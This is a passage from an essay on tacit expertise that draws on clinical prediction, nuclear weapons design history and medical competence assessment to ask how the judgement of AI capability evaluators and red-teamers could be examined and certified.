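Goldberg worked from the clinicians' verdicts, so they did not have to explain how they reached them. An organisation could try the same with an experienced evaluator. It could record her verdicts on several hundred failed runs and fit a formula that predicts them from features such as the number of repeated commands and the share of the token budget left over. The formula might then sort new failures into spurious and real ones better than she does.

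But to find out whether it did, the organisation would need to know which failures were spurious. Goldberg had an independent diagnosis for each patient. Kahneman and Klein list this among the conditions for using a formula, along with a body of similar cases, confidence that the formula includes the right variables, and a low chance that changing circumstances will make it obsolete. Refusals meet these conditions fairly well, as the success of automated scanners suggests, but a judgement that a new model lacks some ability meets hardly any of them.

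These studies are also weaker evidence against experts than they seem, because most of the predictions were about things that are hard to predict, and the formulas were often wrong too. Kahneman and Klein know of no clear case in this research where clinicians missed a strong cue that the formula used. People usually find strong cues if they have enough practice and quick feedback. Formulas do better by using weak cues, which people overlook or apply inconsistently.

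### Designing nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons design is one of the best-studied examples of a craft that has not been fully written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that so much of the skill is held by people that if design stopped for long enough, the world would partly lose the ability to do it and have to reinvent it. The full study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on the history of the first bomb, interviews with nearly 50 current and former laboratory staff, and the record of how other countries got the bomb.

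In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, but less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists had understood the basic physics quite well at the start but had badly underestimated the engineering. Written physics was therefore not enough, but the other knowledge they needed need not have been tacit. Some of it may have been in metallurgy textbooks, a point conceded in the study.

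The interviews are more direct evidence. One designer tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". Others said a new designer with a suitable background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on judgement to decide which of a program's results to believe. They also had to decide whether small scratches on a part mattered, and factories sent one laboratory 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

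Copying was also slow. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. The British had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory, but they took five years and ended up with a different design. But both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, so the totals are weak evidence of how long the design alone would have taken.

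The first nuclear tests don't fit the thesis well. Livermore, the second American laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's written records but few of its veterans, and its first three tests were disappointing. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos's designs, so its results are weak evidence that documents fail without people. Every other country's first test seems to have worked, though most of those countries had no close contact with anyone who had built a bomb before. The need for tacit knowledge may have slowed their work without making it much less likely to succeed.

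Livermore later ran an experiment on this question, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The lab asked three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. But they could describe any test they wanted in writing, and anonymous weapons designers would calculate the result, so they learned from experts they never met. They also produced only a paper design, so the experiment didn't cover manufacturing, where Britain and the Soviet Union had much of their trouble.

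The designers also had a reason to stress how much their work depended on judgement. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, Livermore's main product was nuclear tests, and the laboratory opposed a test ban, arguing that without tests nobody could be sure that ageing weapons still worked. Its one public dissenter, Ray Kidder, replied that experienced designers could judge this without tests, provided that factories could remake the weapons. Both sides relied on designers' judgement but disagreed about what keeps it sound.

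There is less evidence that skill fades when practice stops. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years from 1958. Staff from that period told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust their computer programs too much, particularly once some of the senior staff had left. A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons. But no country has stopped testing for a generation and then tried to start again. The idea is still influential. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) includes the gradual loss of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

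Evaluators can copy a scaffold exactly, so they avoid most of the trouble that other crafts have with castings and scratched parts. But like people in those crafts, they have to decide which results to believe, and their subject changes faster than its textbook. An institute that stopped testing new models for a year would probably keep all its software but lose some of its sense of what a normal transcript looks like.

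### Interviewing experts about particular cases

Cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews, can draw out part of what an expert knows, which places it between the chick sexers' single page and the abandoned textbook. The interviewer takes an expert back through particular incidents and asks what she noticed and what it made her expect, rather than simply asking how she does her job, because people often give inaccurate accounts of why they decided something.

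The best-known example is of nurses in newborn intensive care, some of whom could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked how, the nurses at first couldn't say. The researchers then went through specific cases and collected a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on a general textbook could have been misled.

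The nurses' first answer to "How do you do it?" therefore left out nearly everything useful, although they could describe the cues once someone asked about a relevant case. Crandall and a colleague confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme. The programme spread widely, but that doesn't show it worked. To test it, someone would have to compare new nurses who took the course with others who didn't, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with their two groups of novices.

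Researchers have used parts of this method on red-teamers. Inie and colleagues asked people to think aloud while they attacked a model, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked about particular decisions in published work. An interviewer could go further by sitting down with an evaluator who has just found an artifact in a transcript. They could reopen the transcript together, and the interviewer could ask which line made her suspicious, what she had expected to see there, and what a beginner would have made of it.

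But the nurses' cues could be checked against a blood test that eventually showed whether the baby was infected, and evaluators may have no similar check. If an expert's hunches are wrong, a skilled interviewer will draw out the cues behind them just as well, and trainees will learn to make the same mistakes.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about intuition, but found that they mostly agreed. Klein had spent much of his career studying people like those nurses, and admired them. Kahneman had begun his career assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after the results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

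Both accept that an intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the answer comes to mind without the steps that led to it. On this view, an intuition is trustworthy only if the situation contains stable cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and the person has had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

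Fire commanders meet both conditions reasonably well, since a building that is about to collapse probably gives some warning, and they soon find out whether it collapses. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because once a useful cue is public, the price already reflects it. The cues don't have to be perfect. A good poker player loses many hands but makes money on average.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the term "wicked environment" for one in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. His example is an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them himself.

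Meeting the conditions for expertise in one part of a job doesn't help with the others. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe and poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Experts have trouble detecting it in themselves because good and bad intuitions feel alike, and confidence often depends more on the consistency of the evidence than on its quality. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers now agree that expertise in making decisions emerges only under certain conditions.

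### Which of an evaluator's hunches could be good?

Kahneman and Klein did not discuss AI, but their two conditions divide an evaluator's work quite sharply.

Attacking a model's defences offers the best conditions for learning to make good snap judgements. A red-teamer tries something, reads the reply and usually knows within a minute whether it worked. She can do this a hundred times a day. If P14 has done so for a year, his snap judgements about what will work could well be good. The cues are less stable, though, because developers block attacks and replace models, so he would need to retest his predictions whenever a new model came out.

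Even here, red-teamers get poor feedback on when to stop. One who gives up after 20 attempts never learns whether the 21st would have worked, so she can keep stopping too early for years without finding out. The Glasgow physicists learned to persist partly because they knew the Russians had reported a much higher figure, but evaluators seldom have such a figure to aim for.

Spotting artifacts is in between. If an evaluator suspects that a bug caused a failure, she can fix it, run the task again, and know by the next day whether she was right. Many of these faults come from the test's software rather than the model, so the signs should stay much the same when the model changes. But she gets this feedback only on transcripts that looked odd to her. Chick sexers got around this by cutting open a doubtful bird and looking at its sex organs. An evaluator could ask a colleague to go line by line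 through 20 transcripts that she had passed as normal and tell her what she missed.

An evaluator choosing what to try next also gets quick feedback, because each attempt produces a new score. But Starace's results suggest that the best scaffold for one model may not suit the next, so an evaluator can become very good at improving one model's score and have to start almost from scratch three months later.

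The judgement that a model lacks an ability does worst on both conditions. Suppose an evaluator concludes ten times in a year that a model can't do something dangerous, and other teams later prove her wrong twice. She learns something from those two cases, but the other eight conclusions may be correct, or nobody may have tried hard enough to refute them, and she will be tempted to count them all as successes. A correction may also arrive after the model is out of use.

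Her beliefs can also prevent correction, much as the doctor's unwashed hands did. If she still thinks larger token budgets rarely help, her models will run out of tokens and fail, and each failure will look like more evidence that they couldn't do the task.

The declaration METR asked for in 2024, that the evaluators know of no easy way to do much better, therefore relies on their confidence in the part of the work where confidence is least reliable. Fractionated expertise makes this worse. Someone who has broken every model she has attacked will have earned a reputation, so her employer may believe her when she says a model is harmless, although she has had almost no chance to learn to judge that.

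Her position is still better than a stock-picker's. Cues to a hidden ability may well exist, such as a score that is still climbing when the budget runs out, but she mainly lacks feedback. Evaluators can create some feedback with known-answer models. The team that misjudged four models out of five had only one game to learn from. If it had played 50 and been told the answer after each, it might have learned that double negatives and repeated commands mean very little. But that lesson might not hold for models that nobody had altered.

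An easier precaution is what Klein calls a premortem. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has ended in disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. People tend to come up with more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and doubters feel free to speak. Evaluators who are about to report that a model can't carry out a long cyberattack could imagine that another team has just shown that it can. If three of them write "we stopped at 50 million tokens", they know to try a larger token budget before they publish.

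## How does medicine examine judgement that it cannot write down?

Confidence is a poor guide to whether an expert's judgement is sound, so anyone who has to rely on that judgement needs a way to examine it. Medicine has worked on this problem for decades. Before a hospital lets a trainee work alone, it must decide whether the trainee can recognise a seriously ill patient, even if its experienced staff, like the nurses in newborn intensive care, can't readily explain how they do it.

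Epstein and Hundert (2002), in *Defining and Assessing Professional Competence*, draw on Polanyi and count tacit knowledge as part of a doctor's competence. They also note that experts' shortcuts are hard to assess. An expert may skip a question because she already knows the answer, and a beginner may skip it because he didn't think of it, so an examiner who records only the questions asked can't tell the two apart.

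### Miller's pyramid

In 1990 the psychologist George Miller divided clinical competence into four levels, which medical teachers draw as a pyramid:

- *Knows*: the student can recall the signs of appendicitis. A multiple-choice paper can test this.
- *Knows how*: she can apply that knowledge to a written case, such as a feverish child with stomach pain.
- *Shows how*: she can examine a patient, or an actor playing one, while an examiner watches.
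- *Does*: she examines patients properly on an ordinary working day.

According to *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019), Miller thought that medical schools tested knowledge too much and did too little to find out how students would behave in a real consultation. For example, a student could know every sign of appendicitis and still miss it because she frightened a child into silence.

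A doctor's performance can also differ between the top two levels. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, explains that the highest level concerns what doctors do in normal practice rather than in an artificial test. A doctor who washes her hands in front of every examiner may forget at four in the morning. An examiner who watches her at work sees something closer to what patients care about, but cannot control which patients come in.

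### Stations, bedsides and trust

The objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, dates from the 1970s and tests the third level. Candidates move round a circuit of stations, spending a few minutes at each. A candidate might question an actor who complains of chest pain at one station and examine a knee at the next. Every candidate does the same tasks, usually with a different examiner at each station. Teachers call the actors standardised patients because they learn to present the same symptoms the same way each time.

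The mini-clinical evaluation exercise, or mini-CEX, tests, or nearly tests, the fourth level. A supervisor watches a trainee with a real patient for perhaps 15 minutes, rates the trainee's performance, and discusses it with the trainee. The work is real, although the trainee knows that someone is watching. One trainee may get a cheerful patient with a sore throat while another gets a confused patient with three diseases, so it isn't fair to compare trainees on a single rating.

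In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed basing assessment on entrustable professional activities, which are tasks that a hospital can hand over to a trainee, such as admitting patients overnight or managing an uncomplicated birth. For each activity, a supervisor decides how much supervision the trainee still needs. At first the trainee may only watch. He then does the task with the supervisor in the room, later with her on call, and eventually alone.

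This differs from rating what a trainee has just done, because the supervisor is predicting how he will handle patients neither of them has met. *Entrustment Decision Making* argues that she has to accept some risk and judge that he has enough experience to cope with the unexpected. It therefore proposes adding a fifth level, "trusted", to the top of Miller's pyramid. A supervisor might not let a trainee work alone even after he has handled 20 routine births perfectly, perhaps because he never calls for help.

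Entrustment lets a supervisor use knowledge she can't put into words. She doesn't need to define good judgement to know whether she would go home and leave the trainee in charge. But supervisors can mean different things by trust. In a comparison of training in obstetrics and gynaecology, entrustment meant real independence in the Netherlands, but in Canada it meant expected progress under continued supervision. A certificate used across countries would need to state which meaning the supervisor intended.

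### One case is a poor guide to the next

In the 1970s, many researchers hoped to measure a general skill of medical problem-solving. If doctors had such a skill, a few well-chosen cases would be enough to reveal it. In 1978 Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka reported that a doctor's performance on one case only weakly predicted the same doctor's performance on another. Medical educators call this case specificity.

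Some of the variation comes from what students know about the subject. Chumley (2008), in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, gives the example of two stations that both test counselling, one with a smoker and one with a patient who wants to lose weight. A student who knows a lot about tobacco and little about diet may do well at the first and badly at the second, even if her manner is the same in both. Chumley thinks the scores would agree better if students could read up on both subjects beforehand, as many practising doctors do.

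Case specificity made results in the older clinical examinations depend a good deal on luck. In the "long case", a student spent an hour or so with one patient and then answered examiners' questions. If she had happened to see three patients with the same disease the week before, the examiners might mistake her luck for ability.

The remedy is to use more cases. *Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) collected estimates of the reliability of different examinations. Reliability measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistent the scores would be if the candidates sat the examination again with other cases or examiners. Educators often regard 0.80 as the minimum, and want more for a licence to practise. The table gives the 2005 figures, with small corrections from a later version in *The assessment of Professional Competence* (van der Vleuten, 2018).

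| Examination | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Patient management problem (a full written simulation) | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Oral examination on patient cases | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Long case | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mini-CEX | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
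| Videos of real consultations | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

None of these methods reaches 0.80 in an hour. The OSCE, designed to be objective, and the supposedly subjective oral examination both need about four hours. Each row comes from a single study, and the studies had different designs, so the table can't show which method is best. It does show that an unstandardised method can be about as reliable as a standardised one if candidates see enough cases.

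Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth conclude that the OSCE is reliable mainly because its stations are short. Each candidate meets many cases and many examiners, so one harsh examiner or unlucky case makes little difference to the total. People had previously credited the standard tasks and objective marking that its inventors valued. Long examinations are expensive, though, and Newble (2004) singles out the need for them as a particular concern in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth admit that most assessments in ordinary medical training are too short or too few to be reliable.

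Reliable scores can also be wrong. If every examiner marks down candidates with a foreign accent, the scores will be very consistent from one day to the next. Adding examiners evens out individual quirks but not a shared prejudice.

### What a checklist leaves out

At many OSCE stations the examiner marks a checklist, with items such as whether the candidate asked when the pain started and whether she asked about medicines. Anyone can learn to mark the checklist, and two examiners will usually tick the same boxes.

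Chumley points out that expert doctors differ greatly in what they cover with a given patient, so the committee that writes a checklist keeps only the items everyone accepts. These tend to be questions that need little knowledge of the case.

In Chumley's example, two students see a patient with a headache, and both ask about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something the patient said made her think of migraine. The other is working through a list he uses with every patient. Both get the marks, although a doctor watching them could easily tell that the first student is more advanced. Chumley thinks checklists suit tasks with one best sequence of steps, such as putting in a drip or preparing an aeroplane for take-off.

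A 1999 experiment by Brian Hodges and colleagues gave this worry some support. Medical students, residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) and experienced family doctors each interviewed standardised patients. An examiner filled in a checklist and also gave global ratings, which are overall judgements of how well the person handled the interview. The family doctors scored significantly higher than the other two groups on the global ratings but significantly lower than both on the checklists, so a school that used only the checklists would have rated the most experienced doctors as the least competent. Chumley attributes the low checklist scores to experts reaching a decision in fewer steps, which leaves boxes empty.

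The next step was to find out what experts do differently and write a better checklist. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) filmed 14 students, 14 residents and 14 family doctors in two 15-minute interviews each, and classified everything they said. All three groups spoke more than once every ten seconds on average. Questions made up 76% of the students' remarks and 67% of the family doctors'. The family doctors seemed to order and mix their remarks in characteristic ways, but only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups. The researchers concluded that the patterns were too subtle to count and classify.

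That was a fairly direct attempt to write down a tacit skill, and it mostly failed. It doesn't prove that nobody could succeed, because the study had only 42 people and the researchers classified remarks by type, so they may have missed differences in what the experts asked about. But the experienced doctors had stood out when an examiner judged the interview as a whole.

Global ratings also have weaknesses. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa thesis, analysed two cases from a licensing examination with 1,587 candidates and 190 doctors as examiners. It measured how well the lines on a scoring sheet agree with each other (internal consistency), on a scale that runs up to 1. The rating scales scored 0.87 and 0.79, and the checklists 0.55 and 0.64.

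An examiner who likes a candidate may mark her up on every line, which also makes the lines agree, so this result is weaker evidence for the ratings than it appears. The case ratings correlated most strongly with a separate scale for how the candidate dealt with the patient. The examiners may have been rewarding a pleasant manner when they were supposed to be judging medical skill.

Later results were more favourable to checklists. Internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years took a series of OSCEs with 27 stations in all. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, and ratings rose while checklist scores didn't at only one. These residents were all still in training, whereas the surprising scores in 1999 came from experienced doctors. Checklists may therefore track progress well until doctors know enough to start skipping steps. If so, they would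 be reasonable for testing students but misleading for certifying expertise.

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth conclude more broadly that examiners who break a skill into small pieces may end up measuring trivial things. The patient management problem, which has the lowest reliability in the table, split a case into steps and scored each one, but the scores did not distinguish experts from beginners well.

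### Agreeing with a panel of experts

The script concordance test tries to examine judgement on paper, in cases where good doctors disagree. Its name comes from a theory in psychology that doctors store what they know about each illness as a "script", a network of the features they expect to find. *Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a young woman with a severe headache on one side. Her doctor immediately thinks of migraine and expects nausea. If he finds a fever and a stiff neck instead, the script for meningitis also comes to mind, and he has to weigh the two against each other.

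The test examines one small step of this reasoning at a time. In one question, a 58-year-old woman has had attacks of vertigo for two weeks and feels well between them. The candidate starts with benign positional vertigo as a possible diagnosis, then learns that the attacks last 30 minutes. The candidate marks how this changes the likelihood of that diagnosis on a scale from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (much more likely).

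A panel of experienced doctors takes the test first, and because there is no official right answer, candidates get credit according to how many panellists chose the same answer. If six of ten panellists choose −2, three choose −1 and one chooses 0, a candidate gets a full point for −2, half a point (3/6) for −1, about 0.17 (1/6) for 0, and nothing for +1 or +2. Panellists never have to explain their answers, so the test can use judgement that none of them could put into words.

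Lubarsky and colleagues consider the method well supported, partly because scores consistently rise with training. They also acknowledge its limits. The test supplies the possible diagnosis and the new finding, so it can't show whether a candidate would have thought of the diagnosis or looked for the finding.

Later the same year, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage argued in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (2013) that the scoring itself was unsound. They reanalysed an earlier test and found that candidates could greatly raise their scores by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who marked 0 for every question without reading it would have outscored most of the people who took the test.

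This happens because answers in the middle of the scale tend to collect partial credit. Test writers want questions on which the panel disagrees. When some panellists lean one way and some the other, a few usually choose 0 or a point near it. An answer at either end earns little credit unless it is the panel's most common choice. A candidate with strong and correct opinions can therefore score lower than one who cautiously stays near the middle.

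Lineberry and colleagues also found logical inconsistencies in the scoring. If five panellists think a finding makes a disease more likely and four think it makes it less likely, a candidate can earn most of a point for either of these contradictory answers. The published reliability figures were doubtful too, because researchers had generally not checked whether another panel would have produced different scores. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that nobody should recommend this way of scoring.

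Some of these problems look fixable. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist examinations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, reports that Lineberry and colleagues suggested a three-point scale, which would leave candidates no extreme answers to avoid.

The panel is a harder problem. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* reports that the developers of one such test had to reject a surprising number of questions because their experts disagreed. Some questions were ambiguous, and occasionally a panellist had marked the wrong box, but the developers also found that on some questions some of the "experts" were "simply wrong". They could tell because other doctors reviewed the answers and knew better. If the whole panel had made the same mistake, the test would have rewarded candidates for making it too.

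### Many small judgements

Each of these methods misses something, so van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argued in 2005 that schools should stop looking for the best one and design a whole programme of assessment instead. This is now called programmatic assessment. Over months or years, trainees collect many small assessments of different kinds, such as mini-CEX ratings, OSCE scores and written comments from nurses. Each assessment mainly gives feedback, and no single one can end a trainee's career. A committee then reads the whole record and decides whether the trainee can move on.

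The committee is supposed to do more than calculate an average. *Programmatic Assessment* (2026) compares averaging to telling a patient whose glucose is far too high and potassium far too low that he is fine on average. A student who can't examine the nervous system shouldn't pass just because she is excellent at taking a history from patients with blood disorders.

When the evidence conflicts, van der Vleuten and Schuwirth want the committee to collect more evidence, add more judges or postpone the decision. They compare this to good qualitative research, in which an investigator keeps gathering material until more of it no longer changes the conclusions. A trainee who fails should also have expected it, and if the result surprises him, the feedback during the year has gone wrong.

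Committees need some distance from the trainee. *Many Minds, One Model* (2025) describes them as groups of experts who are independent of the students, and some regulators now require such committees. The people who know a trainee best write the reports, and the committee, whose members have less reason to protect the trainee, makes the decision.

The combined scores can be quite reliable. In July 2026, Özturan, Daylan and colleagues published *Programmatic assessment and competency development in postgraduate medical education*, a systematic review of research on doctors in specialist training. It includes an Irish surgical programme whose workplace assessments, OSCEs and interviews had a combined reliability of 0.89.

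It is less clear what committees add to the scores. Researchers at one American anaesthesia programme compared the committee's ratings with those from the assessment system on 23 separate skills, and the two agreed well on only one. We can't tell from this comparison whether the committee noticed things that the scores didn't reflect or was less accurate.

### Reluctance to fail trainees

A supervisor can judge a trainee to be weak and still pass him. *Coaching and Individualized Learning in Competency-Based Medical Education* (2026) reports that the leaders of some medical schools and specialist training programmes have graduated people they would not trust to treat their own families.

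Özturan and colleagues found several accounts of how this happens. In one Canadian study, supervisors were comfortable watching trainees and coaching them aloud, but feared that written criticism could keep them from being reappointed. They shared their worries in hallway conversations instead, which left the committee with no record. Supervisors in eight American emergency medicine programmes were also reluctant to put criticism in writing, and an evaluation of orthopaedic training in Australia found that some assessors didn't fail underperforming trainees.

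Practical tests can give very different results from supervisors' ratings. When 28 new emergency medicine doctors in the United States were tested at a set of practical stations, between 48% and 93% were competent, depending on the skill. They did especially badly at keeping things sterile and handing over patients. Their supervisors' monthly ratings passed essentially all of them on the same standards. This may be partly because supervisors were judging general performance on the ward, where a lapse in sterile technique is easy to miss. Either way, a hospital that relied on the monthly ratings would not have known which doctors to retrain.

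Trainees have their own reasons to distort the record. Programmatic assessment relies on trainees treating small assessments as chances to learn, but Özturan and colleagues report that many see any assessment as either counting or not counting. Residents asked for assessments mainly to meet promotion requirements and avoided them when unsure of themselves. Some chose lenient assessors or easy tasks. A committee could read 40 favourable reports on such a resident without learning how he copes with a difficult patient.

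Supporters of the approach can reply that a committee, rather than one supervisor, decides whether to fail someone. That should help supervisors who dread the confrontation, but not those who are afraid to write a critical comment, because the committee can only read what they wrote. Adding OSCE stations marked by people other than the programme's own supervisors seems a better protection, at least for skills that can be tested with an actor or a plastic arm.

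### Bias and paperwork

Giving more weight to written comments and group discussion also gives prejudice more influence over the result. Research elsewhere in medical education has found racial disparities in who gets into honour societies, and shown how small differences in assessment can grow into large differences in grades and awards. Özturan and colleagues found no study that tested whether programmatic assessment makes such disparities better or worse. Using many assessors should dilute one person's dislike of a trainee, but it would do little about a bias that most of them share. A fixed checklist, despite its faults, leaves less room for both kinds of bias.

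The system also takes a lot of work. One Canadian family medicine programme with about 150 residents needed a day a week from its director, half a day a week from each of two other leaders, and 36 hours a year from every academic adviser. Building the software took about 600 hours, and maintaining it took 150 to 250 hours a year. Experienced doctors could have spent this time teaching or seeing patients.

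Better software may reduce the burden. In another report from Canadian family medicine, the number of short notes about each resident rose from about eight a year to 59 after the notes went online. But more notes are useful only if supervisors write what they really think, and trainees say that beyond a certain number the assessments become a box-ticking exercise. Weak residents also take up a disproportionate share of committees' time, and committees tend to rely on informal information about them, which is hard to defend if a resident appeals.

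### Does it produce better doctors?

Özturan and colleagues searched five databases for research published since 2005 and found 20 studies that met their criteria, 16 of them from Canada or the United States. None was a randomised trial, and none measured what happened to patients. Only four measured anything close to trainees' competence. The rest mostly examined how well the systems ran, what people thought of them, and whether the scores were consistent.

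The Australian orthopaedic programme collected 46,180 workplace assessments of 571 trainees between 2017 and 2022. After the change to competency-based training, the pass rate in the final examination rose from 66% to 82%, and formal interventions for poor performance fell from 29 a year to 14.

The rise in the pass rate is encouraging, but the programme had no comparison group, so other changes over those years could explain some of it. Interventions may have fallen because fewer trainees were struggling, or because supervisors acted on fewer of those who were. The second explanation is hard to rule out because some assessors avoided failing people.

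Ratings that rise during training are even weaker evidence. Among 3,872 American family medicine residents, 74% reached the expected level on every skill by graduation. But the ratings came from the same system that trained them, and supervisors may give third-year residents higher marks partly because they expect them to be better. Residents would presumably also improve over three years under any system.

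A newer study, *Design, implementation, and evaluation of a programmatic assessment model* (2026), has the same difficulty. It describes an eight-month pilot in a Turkish emergency department that recorded 3,107 pieces of assessment data. Performance improved in five of six areas, and 82.4% of survey respondents wanted to continue. But only 16 residents had scores from both the beginning and the end, and the pilot had no comparison group.

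None of these studies shows that the older examinations produce safer doctors either. Patients' results are hard to trace to one doctor's training. A surgeon's complication rate also depends on her anaesthetist, her nurses and how ill her patients were, and it takes years of operations to measure.

Özturan and colleagues think the main problem is how programmes carry out programmatic assessment, rather than the idea itself. Some programmes have adopted only parts of it. But the same troubles turned up in different specialties and countries, and the review suggests that they are inherent in putting the idea into practice. If supervisors nearly everywhere are afraid to write down criticism, a method that depends on it needs to give them a reason to be less afraid.

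## What would a certificate for AI evaluators show?

Practical hacking exams avoid medicine's problem of supervisors who won't fail anyone. The examiners put a file on a protected computer, and a candidate who can't retrieve it gets no points for it, however promising she seems. OffSec, a company that trains and certifies security testers, runs an exam of this kind called OSCP+. Candidates attack six machines while a proctor watches, then write a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack, so someone who gets in by luck still has to work out how she did it.

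OffSec also has an examination for AI red-teamers, OSAI, in which candidates attack a simulated company network that uses AI systems.

| | OSCP+ | OSAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the attack | 23 hours 45 minutes | 24 hours |
| Further time for the report | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Targets | Six vulnerable machines | Eight machines that carry points, and two with no planted weakness |
| Pass mark | 70 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
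| Use of AI chatbots | Banned | Strongly encouraged |

Machines with an AI-related weakness carry 75 of the 100 points in the OSAI exam, so ordinary hacking skill isn't enough to pass. OffSec warns that candidates who don't use AI will probably find it extremely hard. This is realistic, because evaluators also use AI in their work. But two people who pass six months apart may have had AI assistants of very different ability.

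Both examinations test breaking in, the part of an evaluator's work with the quickest feedback. Neither makes candidates decide whether there is anything left to find, which is an evaluator's hardest decision. OSCP+ candidates know that every machine has a weakness. OSAI includes two secure machines for realism, but candidates don't have to identify them.

Other certificates in AI red-teaming include one from Learn Prompting, whose *AI Red Teaming* recommends that candidates prepare with a six-week course led by the creator of HackAPrompt, a public competition. Competitions also work as informal credentials. The DEF CON winner's prize would presumably impress an employer, but it was for a single submission. If 500 people enter a contest and each has a 1% chance of making a brilliant find by luck, about five will make one. Good results in several contests with different organisers would be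 much better evidence of skill.

Certificates in AI auditing cover a field wider than testing, often called AI assurance, which also includes checking how a company manages its AI systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that the quality of the existing certificates was difficult to judge. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

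### What the EU and the UK ask for

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The chapter for the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation. At a minimum, their evaluators must be as skilled at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model. This standard is sensible, but developers can only guess how skilled those people are.

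The chapter also lists signs that a member of a testing team is qualified:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience, relevant to the risk in question
- having designed a test for that risk that is widely used, or published and peer-reviewed
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience in a related one.

All but the second of these are much like the noisy signals CSET described. A virologist with a PhD may never have read a transcript, which is presumably why the chapter calls for teams that combine technical skill with subject knowledge. Three years' experience is also an awkward measure, because much of what people learn in this field goes out of date within months.

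Signatories also promise to bring in "adequately qualified" outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, but the chapter doesn't specify how they should prove either. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them, so it could avoid outside evaluation by setting a standard nobody meets. A recognised certificate would make it harder to justify a claim that nobody is qualified.

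The provisions on working conditions are more specific. They suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, although METR's own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 took ten. They also suggest engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

EU officials are still working out what "qualified" should mean. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on the question, planned for 15 July. Without a settled definition, the office had to rely on reputation to select them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) says it would choose people by their experience of high-quality evaluations, or by a record of "thought leadership" such as prominent white papers.

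That July, the Commission also adopted rules for the experts it appoints to test models for it, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can demand as much access as a developer's employees have. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. But each call for applicants sets its own criteria for choosing experts. The rules are much more specific about independence than about skill, perhaps because officials can check records of contracts and shareholdings.

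The UK government considered certifying people, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms, and decided to start with people. Certifying a process could suggest that experts agree on the right method when they don't, and would make the method harder to change. Approval under one scheme for security products took an average of six months to a year. Firms' services were too varied for one set of requirements.

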